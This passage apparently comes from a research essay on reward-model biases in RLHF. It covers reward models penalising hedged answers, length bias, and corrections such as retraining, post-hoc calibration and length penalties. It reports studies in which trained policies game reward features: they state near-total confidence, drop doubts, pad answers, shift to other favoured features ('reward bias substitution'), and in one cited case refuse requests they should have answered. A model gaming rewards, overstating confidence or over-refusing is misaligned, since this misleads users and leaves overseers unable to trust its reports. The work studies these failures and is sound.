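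### Changing the hedge and keeping the claim

Tone allows a cleaner edit than length does, because the claim can stay the same word for word:

> The answer is Nouakchott.
>
> I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Nouakchott.

The edit is imperfect because the hedge adds seven words and makes a statement about the writer. But both sentences name the same capital of Mauritania, and a grader with an answer key would mark them the same.

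Looser rewrites don't have this advantage. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that seven language models scored hedged interview answers 0.41 to 1.30 points lower than confident ones. But in one of the paper's printed pairs, where both answers explain Big-O notation, only the confident answer says that it helps engineers evaluate performance. The marks for that pair could reflect the extra content.

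In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test that varied the stated confidence while keeping the response word for word the same. They took chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2". A prompt explained the scale. They drew the numbers at random, so the numbers contained no information about the response. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher number, whether the response was a chosen or a rejected one. When the researchers put high numbers on rejected responses and low numbers on chosen ones, the reward models preferred the rejected response much more often than before.

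Fein and colleagues tested verbal hedges on the five reward models from their length experiment, using the wording in the Nouakchott example. The questions came from four datasets covering trivia, school maths, exam subjects and mixed reasoning tasks. In their view, a good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer last.

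All five reward models broke this order. The first column of figures shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. The second shows how often a wrong answer scored higher with a hedge than without one, given as a range across datasets.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy | Wrong answer scored higher when hedged |
|---|---|---|
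| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% |

The average fall was 22.6 points. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time, so the seven-word hedge usually lowered the score more than correctness raised it.

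A penalty for extra words probably isn't the whole explanation, because DeBERTa gave the hedge a lower score even though it gave higher scores to much longer answers in the length experiment. Comparing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with "I am entirely sure, and I know", which has the same number of words, could rule it out.

A reward model could reasonably prefer the plain version of a right answer if it could tell the answer was right. Fein and colleagues therefore split the questions by whether each reward model had ranked the answers correctly. On maths, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version every time in both groups, so its preference did not depend on whether it could identify the right answer. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the trivia questions. It preferred the plain version of the right answer 85 percent of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and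 24 percent when it hadn't.

Premise 2 thus has better support for tone than for length, because even the four newer reward models penalised doubt in nearly every test.

### A penalty on doubt

The effect seems to come more from penalizing hedges than from rewarding certainty. Zhou and colleagues used the same DeBERTa reward model to score short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. Adding "I'm certain" to a plain answer would therefore tend to lower its score.

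Language models acting as judges show a similar pattern. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most judges gave lower scores to answers with phrases expressing either certainty or doubt, and that doubt lowered scores more. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested three AI reviewers of scientific papers. Adding hedges to a confident version of a paper lowered its score with all three, and adding emphatic words to a cautious version also lowered its score.

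If policies respond to this pattern, we should expect them to leave out doubts more than to insist that they are right. The plain answer is then a better example of the problem than the bulleted bread answer, with its "Absolutely not". Readers may not notice the difference. When Zhou and colleagues showed participants only the opening of a reply, participants chose to rely on plain openings almost 90 percent of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty, but on hedged openings only about 10 percent of the time.

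### What training does to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, and some of the prompts asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10. One run used an ordinary reward model. Another used the same reward model after further training to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

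| Policy | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 41.1% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 44.1% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| PPO, recalibrated reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 47.0% | 0.40 | 0.58 |

On CommonsenseQA, the two trained policies were about equally accurate, but the one trained against the ordinary reward model had almost twice the expected calibration error (ECE). If a policy is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average stated confidence. The sum is nearly 100 percent for the policy trained against the ordinary reward model and about 93 percent for the reference policy. The former therefore apparently stated full confidence on almost every question, as Model A does. Its AUC of close to 0.5 is consistent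 with that.

This is good evidence that optimisation can raise stated confidence without a matching rise in knowledge. It doesn't show whether the policy learned a new behaviour or only began to give high numbers more often than it already did. The distinction matters less here than for length, because the policy's knowledge is the same each time it answers a given prompt, so selecting its most confident answer would probably add no knowledge either.

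The result may also be specific to numbers. In another run, Leng and colleagues used PPO without asking for confidence scores during training, and ECE fell slightly on both datasets. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that a language model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of uncertain cases when it used words, but in 80 percent when it gave a number. A similar PPO experiment that counted hedges in ordinary answers would better test premise 4 for tone. It should also record length, because Lamparth and colleagues count overconfidence among the biases that optimisation can exploit when developers penalise another one.

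### Whether labellers reward confidence themselves

The reward models penalise hedges, but this doesn't refute the earlier objection that labellers choose answers because they sound sure. If they do, premise 1 is false and the fault is in the labels.

Zhou and colleagues support this objection. They searched the preference datasets used to train the DeBERTa reward model and found hedges in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 percent) than in chosen ones (2.72 percent). They conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, not in favor of certainty.

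These counts don't establish a bias, because the same pattern would appear if knowledge made answers both more confident and more often correct, and annotators preferred correct answers. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests of language models, answers with expressions of certainty were right 53 percent of the time and hedged answers 32 percent. Given one answer of each kind, a labeller who ignored tone, picked the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise tossed a coin would choose the confident one about 60 percent of the time, if tone predicts correctness as well within pairs as it does across questions. In the preference data, hedged texts won only 8 percent less often than texts expressing certainty, a smaller gap than this labeller would produce. The comparison is rough, because much of the data consists of summaries and dialogue, where correctness may matter less, but it shows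 that annotators could have produced the gap without disliking hedges.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, give stronger evidence that tone affects people's judgement. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. Judged against the researchers' own careful marking, the crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues leave open which causes which. The instructions also changed the content of the answers, which a word-for-word edit would have avoided. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 percent, though the comparison of errors excludes refusals.

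When labellers can't check an answer, its tone is reasonable evidence of whether the writer knew it, so favouring a confident tone isn't necessarily careless. Tone stops being good evidence once training starts to set it. Causal Goodhart then still happens, but one step earlier than the causal account places it, because the labeller makes the mistake of relying on tone and the reward model copies that mistake accurately.

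Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing people the same wrong claim with and without hedging. Some people would have no way to check the claim, and others would know that it is wrong.

| How the labeller judges | Can't check the claim | Knows the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the claim alone | No preference | No preference |
| By tone, as evidence of knowledge | Prefers the plain version | No preference, or prefers the hedged version |
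| By a dislike of hedging | Prefers the plain version | Prefers the plain version |

The researchers would then score the same pairs with a reward model trained on these labellers' ordinary choices. If the labellers had no preference in either condition and the reward model still penalised the hedge, the causal account would be right about where the fault lies. If their preference for the plain version disappeared once they knew the answer, developers could fix the labels by giving labellers an answer key or time to check. An answer key wouldn't help if labellers simply dislike hedging. Developers would then have to either instruct them to reward well-placed doubt or stop using their votes to measure quality.

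## What happens when one feature is removed from the reward

Fixing the labels is slow and expensive, so developers more often keep their existing labels and try to stop the reward from depending on the feature. The causal account predicts that if extra length is worthless, and the reward stops depending on it but is otherwise unchanged, policies will stop padding and their answers will be no worse.

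Some developers retrain the reward model on edited answers. Others leave the reward model alone and subtract an estimate of the feature's contribution from its score.

### Retraining on edited answers

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote new versions of the answers, some with the same content at a different length (for instance, with filler added or cut) and others with different content at the same length (for instance, with details removed).

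A reference reward model then scored the pairs. If it preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but switched to B when GPT-4o-mini cut A to B's length, Kim and colleagues took the reversal as a sign that length had decided the first comparison. In 47 percent of the pairs, most of the length edits caused a reversal. For those pairs, the researchers trained a reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of A with the same length but worse content.

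They then trained policies with PPO and compared the policies' answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge. They used Odin, the method that separates length from quality and discards length, as a baseline.

| Policy | Mean length (characters) | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, original reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
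| PPO, Odin | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The causal account predicts this outcome. The ordinary win rate is the more convincing figure, because AI judges tend to favor longer answers and these were only about half as long. Brevity alone can't explain the gain, since Odin's policy wrote equally short answers and lost far more often.

However, the retraining also used pairs with degraded content, which taught the reward model to detect missing or wrong details and may account for much of the improvement. The label favoring B over the shortened A is also open to question, because it came from the reference reward model rather than a person. Kim and colleagues assume that a preference between answers of equal length reflects content, but if the reference model scored B higher for its confident tone, the new reward model learned the same mistake.

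The retrained reward model also did surprisingly badly on benchmarks. On RewardBench, where guessing gives 50 percent, the original model picked the better answer in 72 percent of ordinary chat pairs and 33 percent of safety pairs. The retrained model scored between 49 and 53 percent in every category. On Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, retraining raised accuracy from 25 to 49 percent, which is also close to guessing. The model had lost its preference for length, but on these tests it could hardly tell better answers from worse ones. Perhaps it could still rank the policy's own answers, which is all that PPO needs.

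Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models using pairs in which only the rejected answer had a given feature. To make them, they took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. These pairs can push a reward model's weight on the feature below zero, whereas training on ties can only shrink it toward zero.

After joint training against length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models preferred the lengthened answer in 45.2 percent of pairs, down from 60.1 percent. People preferred it in 33.7 percent. The models' rate of disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.6 points, so the retraining reduced their preference for length but did little to improve their ability to distinguish when length is useful. If every changed preference was from the longer answer to the shorter one, the change brought the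 models into agreement with people in about 9 percent of pairs and out of agreement in about 6 percent.

When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against list-like structure, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. People had preferred the structured answers about as often as the reward models did, so there was little error to remove. We should expect this where premise 3 is false. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train any policies, so we can't tell from their results whether exploitation would have stopped.

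All of these edits require the developer to name the unwanted feature first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROME, a method meant to avoid this. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a particular question good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to strengthen or weaken one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the version with more of that attribute. It also trains on pairs that differ mainly in other respects and are labelled as ties. This should reduce its reliance on features that nobody has thought of, but only if the language model lists the right attributes. If the language model lists "thorough" and treats longer answers as more thorough, the reward model will learn to prefer longer answers again.

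### Subtracting an association

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for length without retraining anything. They score a collection of answers, fit a smooth curve of score against length, and subtract from each answer's score the curve's value at that answer's length. The corrected score measures how well an answer does compared with others of its length.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that corrections like this remove an association rather than a causal effect, because the curve describes only existing answers.

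The length model shows why this matters. The three reward models compared earlier all have a mean score of L/2 at length L, so the correction subtracts L/2 from each of them. (I is again informativeness, and C a noisy measurement of it.)

| Original score | Corrected score | Gain per unit of padding, before | Gain per unit of padding, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (L + C)/3 | C/3 − L/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
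| I | I − L/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

After the correction, none of the three scores correlates with length. But only the first reward model's score is now unaffected by padding, and that model gives every answer the same score. The third model never rewarded padding, and the correction has biased it toward short answers.

To subtract the causal effect instead, a developer would have to measure it by editing answers or assume that the data records everything that affects both length and the score. Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data can't justify that assumption.

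### Zero overall, but not for any one prompt

Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang's correction on the five reward models from the length and hedging experiments. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and best-of-n picked one using the original score and one using the corrected score. On AlpacaEval, the correction removed almost all of the correlation between score and length across all prompts, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037.

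Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, though, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the answers picked with the corrected score, after adjustment for length, where 50 percent means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | After | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
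| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

For three of the reward models, the correction turned a mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones.

Removing the overall correlation between length and score can make a reward model penalise longer answers to the same prompt. In an invented example, suppose length varies as much between prompts as it does among the answers to one prompt. Within a prompt, each extra unit of length raises the score by 0.1. Between prompts, each extra unit of average length goes with a score 0.9 higher, perhaps because prompts that call for long answers are also easier to answer well. The slope across all the answers is the average of the two, 0.5. Subtracting 0.5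 from the score for each unit of length leaves a slope of 0.4 between prompts and −0.4 within them. The overall correlation is then exactly zero, but the reward model penalises length within a prompt four times as strongly as it used to reward it.

On the maths questions in GSM8K, the correction went wrong in the other direction. All five correlations within prompts were positive after the correction, and for the four newer reward models they were larger than before. The slope between prompts might well be negative, since hard problems tend to get long answers that score badly. Best-of-n accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent with AllenAI-Llama-8B and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four reward models.

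The harm was mostly small, and a win rate of 48 or 51 percent is close to no change. The clearer finding is that the overall correlation doesn't predict how a correction will affect what optimisation selects.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B with penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, running each setting with four random seeds. They then asked each policy TriviaQA questions, which have short factual answers, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

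| | Reference policy | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The larger penalty shortened the answers, as intended. It also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, and the policy's stated confidence predicted correctness less well (the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. Sycophancy, in the last row, did not change significantly.

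Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their explanation, a policy that can no longer gain reward through length shifts to another feature the reward model favors, in this case confidence. The explanation is plausible because hedges add length and this reward model penalises them.

The numbers support only part of it, however. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 with no penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty. Only 0.04 of that 0.19 increase came from higher confidence, and the other 0.15 came from lower accuracy. Dropping hedges doesn't make a policy forget facts, so something else must have lowered its accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the policy earned more reward through confidence, and they didn't count refusals, which would also lower accuracy. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for accuracy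 under the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

It is also doubtful that this experiment removed a bias. Without the penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped them at 256, so there was little exploitation of length to stop. The larger penalty pushed answers well below their original length. Under it, a policy could raise its reward about as much by cutting 31 tokens as by adding the invented details that Wang and colleagues tested on this reward model. The experiment is good evidence that a strong reward for brevity can do harm in unexpected places, but weaker evidence about what happens when a reward becomes neutral about length.

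Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar case with the opposite side effect. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other policies with a length penalty, and quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. The remaining problem was that the policies were too cautious and refused requests they should have answered. Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples, but if both results are right, it will be hard to predict which feature a penalty will disturb.

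### Why a fixed test set can't certify a removal

Developers usually check a correction by running the new reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can be sufficient. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, so any score computed from the test set is identical in all four, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer. Yet the correction succeeds in some cases and does harm in others.

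The effect of removing length from the reward depends on how length correlates with the other features in the reference policy's answers. Suppose length, confidence and quality each have variance 1 across those answers, and the reward model's score is their sum. For the exact optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1, removing length from the score lowers mean confidence by the correlation between length and confidence, and lowers mean quality by the correlation between length and quality. If either correlation is negative, the corresponding mean rises instead.

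| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the test set, length, confidence and quality are all uncorrelated, so it contains no sign of these differences.

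The result concerns the exact optimum, which real training only approaches. It proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also requires test answers distributed differently from the reference policy's. If the test answers come from the reference policy and the developer knows β, the developer can reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimum would look like. The normal distributions and additive scores only make the calculation easy.

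Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as "substitution", even a decrease, such as the fall in confidence in the table's third row. Removing length from the score makes a policy more confident only if length and confidence are negatively correlated. That could easily be true, since language models sometimes add qualifications when they are unsure, which makes their answers longer. With a correlation of −0.5, removing length would raise mean confidence by 0.5. Confidence would rise even though the reward model's weight on it stayed the same, because rewarding length had been lowering confidence as a side effect.

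A developer can distinguish the four outcomes by training policies with and without the correction, then measuring both quality and the other features in their answers. This test only covers features the developer thinks to measure. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success. Twelve had reported improvements in policies but no measurements of the other features, and five made quality worse in at least one setting. The other 13 were never tested for their effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

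### What a graph with one feature leaves out

The causal account's prediction assumed that nothing else changes. That condition is usually hard to meet when there are several features, because they share causes, though it looks easy in a graph with only one common cause, one feature and quality. For example, doubt can make an answer longer and more hedged, and knowledge can make it longer and more confident. A change that makes short answers more common will therefore also change how often answers express doubt, even if the reward for confidence stays the same.

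Rewarding brevity could also favour sycophantic responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post. However, the GRPO runs showed no clear change in sycophancy.

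Lamparth and colleagues allow that length, besides being linked to hedging and sycophancy, may directly improve quality by making an answer more comprehensive. If so, premise 3 is partly false, and removing all of the reward for length also removes some of the reward for comprehensiveness.

Removing a feature from the reward can lower quality even if premise 3 is true. In the length model, padding is worthless by construction. With a reward model that scores (L + C)/3 and β = 1, exact reweighting raises mean quality by 2/3. If a developer deletes the length term and leaves C/3, the gain falls to 1/3. Half of that loss comes from the smaller scale of the new score, which acts like a stronger KL penalty. Refitting the reward model to C alone gives C/2 and a gain of 1/2, which is still less than 2/3. Length doesn't cause quality here, but it is evidence of informativeness. A policy that only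 selects among its answers benefits from that evidence.

If the policy pads instead, length stops being evidence of quality, and removing it from the score doesn't make responses worse. So the prediction that quality won't suffer relies on premise 4 as well as premise 3. If quality does drop after length is removed, that could mean that length was useful in itself, or that the policy had been selecting rather than padding.

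### A poor correction or a wrong diagnosis

A defender of the causal account can reply that these failures show only that the corrections were bad. Neither correction tested the account's prediction, which concerns what happens when a reward stops depending on length. Huang's correction left the reward depending on length within each prompt, often more strongly than before, and the GRPO penalty replaced any existing dependence with a strong preference for brevity.

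Some evidence supports this reply. Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction by Fein and colleagues, which compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates them, and removes it. On AlpacaEval, this moved the correlation within prompts toward zero for all five reward models. For four of them, the AI judge preferred the resulting choices between 51.5 and 54.4 percent of the time. So the correction that came closer to removing the right dependence also gave better results. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose correlation within prompts moved from −0.061 to −0.011 but whose choices won only 46.2 percent of the time. A poor correction of length is a less convincing explanation for that result, though the method may have removed other information along with length.

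This reply can't be used for every failed removal, because then no result could count against the account. Lamparth and colleagues propose a test in which a developer subtracts a quarter of the estimated contribution of length, then half, and so on, training a policy each time. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too large. If none does, they conclude that the correction removed something informative. They didn't run this test on Huang's correction. The GRPO runs offer a rough version with two penalties. Neither improved accuracy, but a smaller penalty might have.

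However, this test can show that length was informative, but not why. In the length model with exact reweighting, every fraction of the correction lowers quality, even though length has no effect on quality. Finding the cause requires editing the answers. A developer could take answers from a policy trained without the correction, cut the material that training had added, and have readers or an answer key judge both versions. If the shortened answers were just as good, the added length was worthless and the diagnosis was right, even if the correction had failed. If they were worse, the policy had been adding something of value, and a perfect correction would have removed the incentive to provide it.
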